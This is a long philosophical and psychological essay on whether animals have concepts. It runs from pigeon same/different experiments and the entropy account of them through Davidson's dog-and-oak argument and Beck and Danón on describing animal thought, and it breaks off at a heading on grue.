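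The number of things a class lets an animal do seems a better guide to whether it is a concept than the mechanism behind it. A class that affects only whether a pigeon pecks for food has a single use. In the experiments with stripes, the bird's grouping also guided a new choice, which makes it somewhat more like a concept. Urcuioli describes a more suggestive result with budgerigars, which learned to give a high call on seeing one colour and a low call on seeing another before choosing between two patterns. The experimenters then added two new items that required the same choices, and accepted any call. As the birds learned which choice went with each new item, they began to give it the call they had learned for the colour that required the same choice. This resembles extending a word to a new case because it has the same consequences, though Urcuioli warns that another explanation is possible.

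According to the belief hypothesis, each of Vaughan's pigeons may have had one lasting concept, of pictures that bring food, and changed its beliefs about which pictures those were. But that concept alone would not let a bird predict from a few changed slides which others had changed. The bird would also need to remember which slides went together or follow a rule of doing the opposite of what it did before. If it relied on memory, its grouping of the slides lasted through the reversals, so the grouping was not just a record of which slides currently brought food.

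Even so, such a grouping is a strange sort of concept. The slides in one of Vaughan's sets share nothing that a pigeon could discover except that they were grouped together, so the pigeon can be wrong about what belongs in the set only by misremembering the grouping. Someone who classes whales as fish, by contrast, could discover the mistake by studying whales. The set is more like "planet" as used by someone for whom the word means only whatever is on astronomers' list.

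## Same and different: telling an abstract concept from a perceptual stand-in

Vaughan's pigeons had to learn where each slide belonged, but a creature with the concept of sameness can tell whether two things match even if it has never seen either of them. The concept does not depend on how things look, since two identical churches have little in common with two identical puppies except that each pair matches. Psychologists therefore call sameness an abstract concept, and many have ranked it above a concept such as tree.

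A pigeon that gives one response to matching pictures and another to differing ones may not have the concepts of same and different. It may only be responding to how varied the display looks. Using the concepts and judging variety would lead to the same response on many displays, so psychologists separated the two by measuring variety and building displays on which the responses would differ.

### Sixteen icons

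Young and Wasserman's *Simultaneous Same-Different Discrimination* describes four pigeons that learned to peck one button when an array showed 16 copies of one computer icon and another button when it showed 16 different icons. After 4,800 trials they were right 93 per cent of the time, and 79 per cent of the time with icons they had never seen. Transfer to new items is the usual evidence for an abstract concept, so the birds seemed to have learned a concept of sameness.

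The researchers then showed the birds mixtures, such as eight copies each of two icons. Every mixture contained more than one kind of icon, so a bird judging whether all the icons were the same should have pecked "different" each time. Instead, the birds pecked "different" more often as the mixtures became more varied.

To measure variety, Young and Wasserman used entropy, a quantity from information theory:

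H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the proportion of icons in the display that belong to one type, and the sum runs over all the types present. With 16 identical icons, there is one type, so p is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the entropy is 0. With 16 different icons, each type has a p of 1/16, whose logarithm to base 2 is −4. Each type adds 1/16 × 4, or 0.25, so the entropy is 4. A pair of identical icons also has an entropy of 0, while a pair of different icons has an entropy of 1, because each type has a p of 1/2 and adds 0.5.

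Entropy also depends on how evenly the types are spread. In one experiment, every mixture had four types of icon, but in different proportions. An array with 13 copies of one icon and one each of three others has an entropy of 0.99, while an array with four copies of each has an entropy of 2. The pigeons were more likely to peck "different" when the types were more evenly spread. According to *An Information-Theoretic Account of Same-Different Discrimination*, entropy explained 85 per cent of the variation in responses between types of display across three experiments. The number of icon types explained 70 per cent, and the frequency of the most common icon explained 60 per cent.

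### Fewer icons

Whether all the icons in a display are the same does not depend on how many there are, but the entropy of a display of different icons falls as the number of icons falls. In 1997 Young, Wasserman and Garner used this difference to test whether pigeons were using an abstract concept of same and different or responding to entropy. They trained the pigeons on arrays of 16 icons and tested them on smaller ones.

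| Display | Entropy | Answer by sameness | Answer by variety | Pigeons' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 identical icons | 0 | Same | Same | Same |
| 16 different icons | 4 | Different | Different | Different |
| 2 identical icons | 0 | Same | Same | Same |
| 2 different icons | 1 | Different | Same | Same |

The candidates predict different responses only in the last row. An entropy of 1 is closer to 0 than to 4, so a bird that goes by variety should treat two different icons like an array of identical ones. The pigeons consistently did so. They still classified small arrays of identical icons correctly, so having few icons in a display was not enough to confuse them. In a second experiment, pigeons trained on small arrays from the start found the task harder than pigeons trained on large ones. The smaller difference in entropy can explain that result, but unfamiliarity cannot.

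The calculation assumes that equal steps in entropy matter equally to a pigeon. Young and Wasserman, in *The pigeon's discrimination of visual entropy*, later found that a logarithmic scale fits pigeons' behaviour better. This scale shrinks the differences among highly varied displays, so a display of two different icons should seem closer to one of 16 different icons than it does on the original scale, but the birds still grouped it with displays of identical icons.

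Sameness has other possible stand-ins besides variety. Katz, Wright and Bodily, in *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning*, describe a task in which pigeons reported whether an array contained one item unlike the rest. Accuracy fell from 81.5 per cent with six items to 78.3 with four and 74.7 with three. If the birds had been judging variety, accuracy should have risen, because entropy, a measure of variety, rises from 0.65 to 0.81 and then 0.92 as an array with one odd item shrinks. Katz and colleagues suggest that the birds looked for an odd item, which stands out less when fewer others surround it. What a pigeon learns about "different" displays therefore seems to depend on the displays used in training.

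Even the variety account leaves some role for sameness. Young and Wasserman point out in *Successive Same-Different Discrimination* that seeing variety in an array depends on the visual system's ability to detect whether items are the same. On this account, a pigeon's eyes and brain respond to matches between icons, but the bird has no concept of a match that it can apply to two icons on their own.

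### Pairs and larger training sets

Katz and colleagues argue that an animal with a true concept of sameness should be able to apply it to two items, the simplest case, and should be as accurate with new items as with familiar ones. Suppose a bird is right 90 per cent of the time on familiar pairs and 70 per cent on new ones, when guessing would give 50. It may use the concept on some trials and memory on others, or it may rely entirely on resemblances to pairs it remembers.

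Their experiments used two pictures and a white rectangle. The animal had to touch or peck the lower picture if the two pictures matched and the rectangle if they did not. Training began with eight pictures, which make 64 ordered pairs, and the researchers repeatedly doubled the number of pictures. After most of the increases, they tested the animals with new pictures, using each only once so that the animals could not learn the answers.

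At first the pigeons did not transfer what they had learned. With training sets of 64 and 128 pictures, they did better than chance on new pairs but worse than on familiar ones. With sets of 256 pictures and up to 1,024, they did equally well on both. Rhesus and capuchin monkeys did equally well on both starting at 128 pictures. A set of 256 makes 65,536 ordered pairs, so a pigeon is unlikely to have learned the correct response to each one separately.

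More practice alone did not produce the change. Other pigeons received as much training with the original eight pictures and showed no transfer. Some of them took all the transfer tests and others took only the last, so experience with the tests could not explain the difference either.

However, Zentall, Peng and Mueller (2022), in *Pigeons learn two matching tasks, two nonmatching tasks, or one of each*, point out that larger sets also make it harder to rule out resemblance to a remembered picture. A pair of identical new flowers might remind a pigeon of a pair of identical flowers from its training. Katz and colleagues reply that transfer correlated little or not at all with how similar people judged the new pictures to the old ones. This is reasonable evidence that resemblance doesn't explain the transfer, provided pigeons and monkeys see roughly the same resemblances as people.

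Zentall and colleagues also looked for signs of a shared concept during learning. They gave each pigeon two tasks, one with red and green and the other with yellow and blue. Some birds had to choose the matching colour in both tasks, some the non-matching colour in both, and the rest had one task of each kind. If a pigeon learns to choose what matches, learning one matching task should help it learn the other, while having one task of each kind should cause interference. All three groups learned at about the same rate. The researchers suggest that a pigeon may first learn what to do with particular colours, and that the relation between the colours may matter only once it knows the task well.

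The kind of practice matters as well as the number of pictures. Wright's *Learning Strategies in Matching to Sample* describes pigeons that saw a cartoon, called the sample, and had to choose the matching one from two others. The cartoons were a duck, an apple and some grapes, which can be arranged in 12 different displays. Each bird trained on six displays and was later tested on the other six. Birds that had pecked the sample only once, or not at all, performed at chance on the new displays, which should have been easy for a bird that had learned to match duck to duck. Wright concludes that they had memorised each display as a whole picture and learned whether to peck left or right. Birds that had to peck the sample 20 times before choosing did as well with entirely new cartoons as with the original three.

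These results are good evidence that pigeons can learn more than particular pictures, but they do not show whether the birds respond to sameness or to variety. Every matching pair has an entropy of 0 and every differing pair has an entropy of 1, so a bird trained on pairs could use either. The pigeons that responded "same" to two different icons had trained on arrays with an entropy of 4. A pigeon trained on pairs might also respond to variety, but with a lower threshold.

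### Swapping the two responses

Goodman (2011), in *Same/Different Reversal Learning in Pigeons (Columba livia)*, took four pigeons that had already shown full transfer with pairs and reversed the rewards. The birds now had to peck the rectangle for a match and the lower picture for a difference. After they had learned this, Goodman kept reversing the rewards. The 1,024 training pictures can form more than a million displays.

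In the first session after a reversal, the pigeons were right only about 30 per cent of the time, so they were still following the old rule. They eventually reached about 82 per cent, but relearning took roughly as long after later reversals as after early ones. Vaughan's pigeons improved with practice, though only over many more reversals than Goodman used.

During a later reversal, two of the four birds also saw new pictures. Throughout relearning, they appeared to be as accurate with these as with familiar pictures. Goodman did not test this statistically because the other two birds had not finished the experiment. If the result holds for more birds, it suggests that the pigeons changed their response to a whole class of pairs, including pairs they had never seen. Like Vaughan's birds, they would have kept a grouping and changed only their response to it, but that grouping could be based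 on variety just as easily as on sameness.

### Matching one relation to another

A more demanding task is relational matching to sample. The sample is now a pair of items, and the animal has to choose another pair whose members have the same relation. For example, if the sample is two identical stars, the correct choice could be two identical moons, and the wrong one a cup and a key. The items in the correct pair don't look like those in the sample.

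The philosopher Erik Nelson relies on this task in *A Sellarsian Argument for Nonlinguistic Conceptual Capabilities* (*Synthese*, 2024). He describes an experiment by Smirnova and colleagues (2021) with crows and amazons, a kind of parrot. The researchers first taught the birds to match cards by colour, shape or number of items. The birds were right 79 per cent of the time with new cards. They were also right 82 per cent of the time when matching by size alone, which they had not practised.

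The researchers then mixed in relational trials. The birds were right on 73 per cent of these and on 75 per cent of the ordinary matching trials in the same sessions. They had never been trained on relational trials, and their rewards on those trials did not depend on choosing correctly, so they could not have learned the answers from rewards. According to a talk abstract on World Wide, pigeons and baboons have also learned relational matching, but it remains controversial how far animals can perceive relations between relations.

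### Nelson's argument

Nelson wants to show that these birds have concepts by a standard that sceptics accept. He starts from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who held that only particular things exist and that awareness of anything abstract requires concepts. Sellars at first thought such awareness also required language. Nelson follows Sellars's later work, which allows for representations without language.

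On Sellars's account, an animal can get around without concepts by "picturing" the world. The animal has an internal map whose parts correspond to things around it, and features of the map correspond to features of those things. On a road map, for example, a circle's position shows where a town is, and its size can show the town's population. Nelson argues that such a map is enough for ordinary matching. An animal could mark large shapes one way and small shapes another, then choose the card with the same mark as the sample.

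Nelson argues that picturing is not enough for relational matching, because sameness is not a feature of either item on a card. Sameness also requires a further concept, such as suit or colour. Someone handed a pack of cards and asked whether they are different cannot answer until she knows whether the question is about suit, colour or something else. Nelson compares this with Gottlob Frege's observation that nobody can say how many there are in a pack without knowing whether to count cards or packs. He concludes that sameness and difference apply to ways of classifying things, and that a creature must be aware of them as abstract relations to pass the test.

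Sensitivity to variety is a serious alternative to this explanation. Each card in a relational test has two items, so a bird might match uniform cards with uniform cards and mixed cards with mixed cards just by seeing how varied each card looks.

One of Nelson's examples shows that overall variety would not always be enough. The sample has a red circle and a yellow circle. One choice has a green square and a green cross, and the other has a green square and a blue cross. The second choice is correct because its two colours differ, as they do in the sample. Yet all three cards contain two different items, so each has an entropy of 1, and overall variety cannot distinguish the choices. Variety in colour alone can, because it is 1 for the sample and the second choice but 0 for the first.

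The bird would still have to attend to colour rather than shape. Nelson's account of ordinary matching suggests how it could. He proposes that birds may learn to look for whatever feature the two choices do not share. Here both choices vary in shape but only one varies in colour, so a bird that attended to this difference could solve the task by variety in colour.

Nelson might reply that variety is abstract too. Entropy is always the entropy of some variable, such as colour or shape, so it needs a further concept just as sameness does. But if that makes a response to variety conceptual, the pigeons that responded "same" to two different icons were also using an abstract concept, though evidently not the concept of sameness. The birds might instead detect variety as the eye detects a rough texture, without representing any types of thing. In that case, our need for a further concept to describe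 what a bird responds to does not show that the bird has one.

In *The Nonlinguistic Mind*, Nelson (2024) considers a map that places the marks for two items close together if the items are the same and far apart if they differ. He objects that the map could then no longer show how far apart the items are, which an animal needs to know. He cannot completely rule out that a bird uses distance this way only during the experiment, but he thinks this unlikely because the birds passed without practising relational trials. His objection also assumes that every feature of the map is already in use. A road map that uses size and position can still put a dashed line around certain towns, and an animal's map might mark pairs of matching items in a similar way.

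Some philosophers would deny that the birds have the concept of sameness even if they did respond to it. Robert Brandom holds that a parrot trained to say "red" lacks the concept red unless it can also infer, for example, that a red thing is not green. By that standard, a crow would have to draw conclusions from sameness, which relational matching does not test. For example, if one card matches a second and the second matches a third, the crow might infer that the first matches the third.

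Experimenters could test more directly whether a crow matches relations or amounts of variety by changing the number of items, as Young, Wasserman and Garner did. Suppose the sample is a pair of different icons, and the choices are 16 identical icons and 16 different ones. A crow that matches relations should choose the different icons, while one that matches variety should choose the identical icons, because the sample's entropy of 1 is closer to their entropy of 0 than to the different icons' entropy of 4.

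A crow that chose the different icons might still be going by relative variety, meaning entropy as a share of the highest possible for that number of icons. This is 100 per cent for both two different icons and 16 different icons. To test this, the next sample could be 15 identical icons and one odd one, with a choice between two identical icons and two different ones. The sample's relative variety is only about 8 per cent, so a crow going by relative variety should choose the identical pair, while a crow going by whether all the icons are the same should choose the different pair.

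An experimenter can keep testing refined versions of the variety account in this way as long as each one classifies some display differently than sameness does. If two concepts classified every possible case the same way, no display could distinguish them.

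## The dog and the cat in the tree: how precisely an animal's concept can be stated

The philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story in *Thoughtless Brutes* to show that dogs think. A dog chases a neighbour's cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see this, runs on to the oak, rears up against the trunk and barks at the branches. People watching from a window would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm held that they would almost certainly be right.

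Davidson, in *Racionalne životinje*, a translation of his essay *Rational Animals*, asks what exactly a dog believes if it believes that a cat went up an oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, or that it went up the same tree as last time? Davidson finds such questions hard to make sense of. They matter for concept change because an experimenter who cannot say which concept a dog has may also be unable to say whether another has replaced it.

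### One tree, many descriptions

A true report of what someone believes can become false if we replace one description of a thing with another description of the same thing. A neighbour who wrongly thinks the maple is older than the oak may believe that the cat went up the oak but not that it went up the oldest tree in sight. Davidson thinks this feature distinguishes reports of beliefs from other talk. He doubts that we can tell which replacements would make a report of the dog's belief false.

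We could try to avoid the problem by saying only that the dog thinks, of that oak, that the cat went up it. The speaker then identifies the tree without claiming anything about how the dog identifies it. Davidson replies that the dog must still think of the tree in some way, and asks which way would suit a dog. To think of it as a tree, he argues, the dog would need many general beliefs, such as that trees grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. No fixed list is essential, but without a good number of such beliefs we have no reason to say the dog is thinking about a tree, let alone an oak.

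Some of his questions seem easier than he suggests. If a dog never treats old trees differently from young ones, we have no reason to think it has the tree's age in mind. An experimenter could test whether it thinks of the tree as the one from last time. She could let a cat escape several times up a rough post by the gate, then swap that post with a smooth one from across the garden while the dog is away. If the dog loses sight of the cat in the next chase and runs to the gate, it is probably relying on the place; if it runs to the rough post, it is probably relying on how the post looks or smells. Such results would narrow down how the dog thinks of the post, though perhaps never to a single English word.

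### A network of beliefs

Davidson's general argument from the network of beliefs to language goes roughly as follows:

1. We can identify a belief only by its connections with other beliefs. A belief with different connections would be a different belief.
2. Some of these connections are logical, so a believer's beliefs must largely fit together. Most of them must also be true.
3. Hopes, fears and intentions depend on beliefs in the same way. Doubting that the cat went up the oak takes as many beliefs about cats and oaks as believing it.
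4. Nobody should therefore credit a creature with even one thought without good reason to think that its behaviour has a very complex structure.
5. Only a creature with a language behaves in such a complex way.

Davidson concedes that these considerations are not a proof, and suggest only that there can hardly be thought without language. He does not mean that every thought needs a sentence to express it, or that thinking is a kind of talking.

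The last step is the weakest. A dog may treat trees as things that stay put, that cats can climb and dogs cannot, and that carry the scent of other dogs. Few of these beliefs are on Davidson's list, but his first step requires only that a belief be connected to other beliefs, not that they be the ones a person would have. Even among people, Haslanger's vet and dog owner share a concept despite knowing very different amounts about dogs. The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock argued in 2000 that Davidson's points about networks limit what animals can think but don't rule out simple thoughts that an animal can show in its behaviour.

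It is also unclear why speech should count for so much more than other behaviour. We would credit a silent stranger with beliefs after watching her search her bag and turn back towards her house. Davidson could answer that she has a language even when she isn't using it, but then he needs a separate argument that having beliefs requires having a language.

### Being wrong and noticing it

Davidson argues that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, and that it can have this concept only if it has language.

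Davidson first considers the objection that we successfully explain and predict what dogs do by attributing beliefs and desires to them. He replies that this success does not settle whether a creature has beliefs. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain a missile's path by saying that it wanted to destroy the aeroplane and believed it could do so by turning. The explanation would fit everything he had seen and would still be wrong. Davidson admits that most animals are much more like people than missiles are, and that we often have no better way to explain their behaviour.

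Davidson uses surprise to argue for the first step. A man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, and then finds the pocket empty, is surprised because he notices that things are not as he believed. On Davidson's account, he then has a belief about a belief. Davidson also considers a story by the philosopher Donald Weiss about Arthur, a superdog from another planet who has no language and no company. Arthur heats an unfamiliar metal and hammers it, but it stays as hard as before. He tries again more slowly, paces about, then sits staring for fifteen minutes. Suddenly he jumps up and builds a much bigger fire, and this time the metal gives way. Weiss takes this as strong evidence that Arthur has reflected on his beliefs. Davidson objects to Weiss's loaded descriptions of Arthur's movements, but agrees that if Arthur really is surprised, he has beliefs and thinks about them.

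The second step is supposed to show why Arthur would need other speakers. *Donald Davidson*, a set of university teaching notes, illustrates it with two monkeys that scream at lions. Each learns to respond to the other's scream as it would to a lion. If one monkey, in poor light, responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle, the other can observe that the response was wrong. By responding to each other's wrong responses, the monkeys could begin to enforce something like rules of language. A lone monkey that failed to climb a tree would suffer for it, but on this view it could not think that it had made a mistake.

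Davidson admits he cannot show that communication is the only source of the idea of a mistake. The first step is also open to question, because a creature can find that the world does not match what it expected without classifying its earlier state as a belief. Xu and Carey's 12-month-olds seem to have expected two objects behind a screen, but few people would infer from their looking times that they had the concept of a belief. If Malcolm's dog stopped barking, sniffed around the oak and ran to the maple, it would have corrected itself by attending to the cat, without needing to think about its own mind.

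Malcolm holds that a dog can believe that the cat went up the oak, but that only a creature with language can be aware of believing it. He and Davidson therefore agree that reflecting on beliefs takes language, but Davidson thinks that having them does too. *Davidson on Believers* argues that, on the most plausible consistent readings of Davidson's arguments, at least one premise is empirically false.

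### Finding words for a dog's belief

In 1979 the philosopher Stephen Stich approached the problem by examining how we report beliefs. When we say what another person believes, we use a sentence that could express a similar belief of our own. This works well when the person's other beliefs resemble ours. A dog's other beliefs don't, so none of our sentences seems to fit what it believes.

*El pensamiento animal y su expresión lingüística* (Danón, 2016) works through the example of a dog digging for a bone, which shows how hard it is to find a word that fits an animal's concept. The dog knows that it can chew the bone, eat from it and play with it. It presumably does not know that bones belong to skeletons or that they can heal, so "bone" credits it with too much. "Food" is too broad, because the dog prefers bones to vegetables and noodles and treats bones differently. "Food" also credits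 the dog with too much, since the dog is unlikely to know that every animal must eat to survive.

Stich accepted that some inner state in a dog works like a belief, in that it combines with the dog's desires and makes it dig. But a belief is always a belief that something is so. Stich thought it unclear whether the state counts as a belief if nobody can say what the dog takes to be so, and he gave no definite answer.

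The obvious reply is that similarity comes in degrees and that we tolerate large differences among people. We say that a three-year-old believes her grandmother is ill, although the child knows very little about illness. Glock makes the related point that our words for thoughts fit an animal's thoughts awkwardly, because the words have connections that go beyond anything the animal does. He does not think this makes every report of an animal's thoughts false.

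The psychologists Nick Chater and Cecilia Heyes (1994) made a similar challenge to their own field, claiming that psychological theories of concepts give no clear sense to the statement that an animal without language has a concept. To study prototypes, for example, researchers can ask people which properties are typical of birds, and the word "bird" settles which category the answers are about. With a pigeon trained on photographs, they can find out which features make it peck, but they chose the category of trees themselves. Adding that the pigeon has a concept of a tree may then tell us nothing more about it. Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, had already made much the same complaint about how others cited Herrnstein's experiments. To answer it, someone had to say what more an animal would have to do to show that it has a concept.

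### Recognising death

Allen and Hauser distinguish recognising an X from recognising something as an X. Anyone can learn to pick out distributors, which are parts of some car engines, by their shape. A person who also knows what distributors do can recognise one with an unfamiliar shape and reject a part that has the right shape but does something else. She represents distributors in a way that does not depend entirely on how they look.

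Ants of the species *Pogonomyrmex barbatus* have only the simpler ability. The biologist E. O. Wilson described how a worker that meets a decomposing corpse in or near the nest examines it with her antennae and carries it to the refuse pile. Workers did the same with bits of paper treated with an extract from corpses, and with live nestmates daubed with oleic acid, a chemical that dead ants give off. Normally only dead ants smell of oleic acid, so the workers recognise dead nestmates, but Allen and Hauser deny that they recognise them as dead. People can change what they take as evidence of death. Since the introduction of cardiopulmonary resuscitation, a missing pulse has still counted as evidence, but is no longer conclusive.

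Allen and Hauser propose two experiments to find out whether other animals are more like ants or people. The first uses vervet monkeys. When a hidden loudspeaker plays an infant's distress call, its mother looks towards the speaker, and other females look at the mother. The experimenters would play a recorded call from an infant that had recently died. If the mother looked as usual, they would learn little. If she became agitated or began to search, that could mean she thought the infant was nearby, or that she was startled because she had thought it was dead. It could help to compare, for example, a mother who saw a leopard carry off her infant with another female who knew only that the infant was gone.

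The most interesting result would be no response. Young vervets rarely leave the group for more than an hour or two, so a mother who thought her infant was only missing should search when she hears its call. If she ignored the call within days of losing the infant, too soon to have gradually stopped responding to it, she might have recognised that the infant would not return. But she might also have failed to hear the call, or taken it for another infant's. Allen and Hauser acknowledge that a lack of response is hard to interpret.

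The second experiment would work with many species. The experimenters drug one animal so that it falls unconscious and its vital signs weaken, record how its companions behave, and let it recover in front of them. Later they drug the same animal again, and then a different one. If the companions react the same way every time, they probably do not distinguish death from its signs. If they become more cautious, even with the second animal, they have changed what they treat as evidence of death. They should still react normally after seeing an animal killed, which would show that they had not stopped responding to all motionless bodies.

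Both designs are thought experiments, and Allen and Hauser discuss serious ethical objections to carrying them out. They do not claim that success would show which concept an animal has. An animal may avoid a body because it classifies it as dead, or because it classifies it as something else, such as permanently unresponsive. They think we could still conclude that the animal has some concept despite this uncertainty.

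### What else a concept might require

Allen returned to the subject in 1999 and proposed that an animal has a concept of X if it can systematically distinguish some Xs from other things, detect some of its own mistakes, and use what it detects to distinguish Xs better. He meant these conditions to answer the objection that talk of animal concepts has no empirical content. They require the animal to detect mistakes but not, as Davidson's argument does, to think of them as false beliefs.

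A male wasp that mates with a hammer orchid, which resembles a female wasp, shows why the second condition matters. According to the teaching notes on Davidson, the wasp makes no mistake by its own standards, because it does not distinguish between mating for its own sake and mating to produce young. If wasps learned to inspect orchids more closely after being fooled, that would be some reason to think they had been looking for females. A sceptic could still say that an unrewarding flower had merely become less attractive.

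Elisabeth Camp, another philosopher, starts instead from Evans's generality constraint, which requires concepts to recombine freely. A dog that can think that the cat is in the tree and that the ball is under the sofa should also be able to think that the cat is under the sofa. Camp adds that a concept must be usable when nothing present prompts it, and argues that animals can show this without language by working out how to reach a goal they cannot currently perceive.

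Danón describes how an animal could seem to have a concept without being capable of recombination. When a dog backs away from another dog that is about to attack, we say it sees that the other dog is angry. It may be responding only to one particular combination of posture, face, sound and smell. If so, it may have nothing corresponding to "angry" that it could apply to a cat or a person whose anger looks different. Danón favours a graded standard on which animals that come close to satisfying the generality constraint, without fully satisfying it, have concepts of some kind.

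Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels (2007) proposed a standard for having concepts that demands more than simple discrimination but less than full recombination. They require an animal to be able to attribute several properties to one thing and one property to several things, and to represent a property as one of a range, such as red as one of the colours. They credit the grey parrot Alex with concepts, partly because he could answer questions about both the colour and the shape of an object. But Alex had learned English words for these properties, so his answers don't show what a parrot could do without them.

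The last column of the table gives invented examples of what a dog might do.

| Proposal | What it requires | What a dog might do |
|---|---|---|
| Allen and Hauser | A representation separate from its perceptual signs | Stops relying on fresh claw marks after they mislead it |
| Allen | Discrimination, detection of errors, improvement | Leaves the oak unprompted and watches for swerves in the next chase |
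| Camp | Recombination and independence from present stimuli | Checks under the sofa for the cat, though it has only ever found balls there |
| Newen and Bartels | Several properties for one thing, one property for several things, and properties grouped into ranges | Chooses among posts by height in one task and by texture in another |

A dog could pass one of these tests and fail another. The pigeon that keeps its grouping of pictures through many reversals has a stable, useful class, but nobody has shown that it recombines that class with anything.

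### Correcting a concept or replacing it

Allen's conditions imply that an animal that detects its mistake and improves has a better grasp of the same concept rather than a new one, because the mistake and the improvement are judged by the same standard. Similarly, people who learned that a missing pulse doesn't always mean death changed what they took as evidence of death, but were still trying to detect the same thing.

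An animal whose concept has been replaced should start treating different things as mistakes. Imagine a vervet that classifies other monkeys only as moving or motionless. When a drugged companion gets up, this vervet has nothing to correct, because the companion was motionless and now is not. Suppose the vervet later begins to react to such recoveries as if it had been wrong about the companion, and starts checking other motionless monkeys before abandoning them. It now seems to be looking for something that stillness is only a sign of, and this would be fair evidence of a new concept.

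A vervet that had the concept of death from the start, but was slow to learn that stillness is a poor sign of it, might behave the same way. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter would have to know what counted as a mistake for the vervet before its behaviour changed. She could use other tasks to find out, such as testing whether it searches for companions it has seen lying still, but she would again face Davidson's question about how the animal thinks of what it sees.

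### Four explanations of why the words do not fit

Jacob Beck published the most systematic treatment of that question in 2013. As Danón presents it, he accepts that animals have mental states with content and asks why we cannot state this content precisely in words. He considers four explanations:

- **Too little time.** Researchers are on the right track and will find the words eventually. Beck replies that forty years of experiments have taught us a lot about animals' minds without producing a single precise sentence of this kind.
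- **Silence.** Animals cannot tell us what they think. Beck replies that we often learn what people think without asking. To find out whether someone prefers pears to apples, we can offer her both several times.
- **Unfamiliar content.** Animals divide up the world in ways that are strange to us. Beck replies that people master strange ideas with enough study, as physics students do with mass and historians of philosophy do with Aristotle's *psyche*. He also cites Carey's evidence that people share many basic representations, such as those of physical objects, with other species.
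- **A non-linguistic format.** Animals' representations have a different structure from sentences, as pictures do.

Beck prefers the last. No description of the *Mona Lisa*, however long, will capture exactly how she smiles, because a picture conveys detail in a way that sentences do not. If animals think in something more like pictures, our sentences will fail to capture their thoughts exactly for the same reason.

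Danón defends the third explanation. She borrows Daniel Dennett's distinction between expressing a thought, which requires words with the same content, and describing it, which requires only words about that content. A scholar can use footnotes and long comparisons to describe what Aristotle meant by *psyche* and still have no English expression that means the same. Translators have struggled with some ancient terms for far longer than forty years. Beck's examples therefore show that we can come to understand unfamiliar content, not that we can put it into our own words. Danón replies similarly to the evidence from Carey. Even if people share basic representations with other animals, these may divide up the world differently from the concepts that our words express.

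She also argues that format cannot be the whole explanation. "Woman" leaves out most of the detail in the *Mona Lisa*, but it is accurate as far as it goes. With animals, even very general words misdescribe what is represented. Female vervets who look at the mother of a calling infant must represent some link between mother and infant. "Mother" seems too rich, because the monkeys may not know that mothers give birth to their young. "Relative" covers more cases but adds the idea of shared blood or genes. Unlike "woman" for the painting, such words are too general in one respect and too specific in another.

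Danón still gives format a role. Any sentence can be negated, but it is controversial whether a picture or a map can represent that something is not so. If we say that one chimpanzee thinks another is its superior, our sentence may lead us to assume that the first could also think that the other is not its superior. In a child's drawing, a triangle may be a roof or an ice-cream cone depending on what surrounds it, whereas "green" means the same in a sentence about a roof as in one about a leaf. On her account, differences in format lead us to expect the wrong combinations and inferences, and differences in content make our words misdescribe what the animal is thinking now.

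Danón's case for unfamiliar content is persuasive against Beck, but she may overstate what human concepts require. People had the concept of a mother long before anyone knew about genes, and a small child can have it without knowing about birth. If "mother" requires less than Danón supposes, it may fit the vervets better. She also suggests that vervets might not pair a birth mother with an infant that another female has adopted. Experimenters could test this by playing the infant's call from a loudspeaker and seeing which of the two females the other vervets looked at. If they looked at the one who raised it, "the female who looks after that infant" would be a better description than "mother".

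### Mind, evidence or language

Part of the difficulty with Malcolm's dog comes from English. "Oak" and "tree" belong to a human system of classification, and a sentence that uses them suggests inferences that the dog probably cannot make. This is a reason to describe the dog's thought at greater length rather than to deny that the dog has one. The description would include what the dog would chase, where it would look and what would make it give up.

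Much of the rest comes from our evidence, which is thinner than it needs to be because experimenters often test animals in ways that suit people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021), dogs fail the usual test of self-recognition, in which an animal must use a mirror to notice a mark on its forehead. But they spend less time sniffing their own urine than that of other dogs, which suggests that they recognise themselves by smell. A dog may likewise know the oak mainly by its scent, and a philosopher watching from a window would not know how the dog tells it from the maple. The encyclopedia also reports a complaint that critics hold research on animals to a higher standard than research on people, and sometimes expect it to solve sceptical problems.

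Some of the difficulty may also come from the dog's mind, which may not draw the distinctions we ask about. If nothing the dog does depends on whether a tree is the oldest in sight, its thought may be no less definite than ours but not concern age. A deeper indeterminacy would arise only if two different descriptions of its thought fitted everything the dog could ever do. W. V. Quine thought this could happen even with human speakers.

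An experimenter can still detect a change in an animal's concept, even if English has no word for the old concept or the new one. With the vervets, she could record which female the others look at when they hear each infant's call, including the calls of adopted infants, and which calls make them search. If the females later paired infants with adults differently in all these tasks, including for infants born since the first test, she would have evidence that their grouping had changed.

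## Rabbit parts and grue: concepts that behaviour may be unable to separate

Quine worried that behaviour may not settle what a creature thinks. This worry is serious only for some pairs of concepts, depending on where the two differ. The table ranks four grades of difference from easiest to hardest to test.

| Where the two concepts disagree | Example | Test without words |
|---|---|---|
| On things the creature has already met | Heavy and dense, for a child who has handled a large aluminium block and a small steel one | See how she sorted the blocks |
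| Only on things it has not yet met | Sameness and low variety, for a pigeon that has seen only arrays of 16 icons | Show it two different icons |
| On nothing that exists, though they could have disagreed | Blue bowls and metal bowls, in a house where all the metal bowls are blue and all the others are yellow plastic | Make a blue plastic bowl |
| On nothing that could exist | Three-sided figures and three-angled figures | Hide the corners or the sides |

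Suppose a dog in that house always gets its dinner from a metal bowl. Its owner cannot tell from its behaviour whether it expects food in metal bowls or in blue ones. Once she makes a blue plastic bowl, the two concepts no longer apply to the same things, and she can see whether the dog waits beside it. She should let the dog lick the bowl first, because a dog looking for metal might otherwise take blue as a sign of it.

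No polygon has three sides and four angles, but behaviour can still provide some evidence of whether an animal classifies triangles by their sides or their angles. A pigeon trained to peck at triangles might keep pecking when the experimenter covers the middle of each side, and stop when she covers the corners. This would suggest that it classifies the figures by their angles. However, it could be using corners as a sign of three sides, just as a doctor uses a missing pulse as a sign of death.

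### Green and grue

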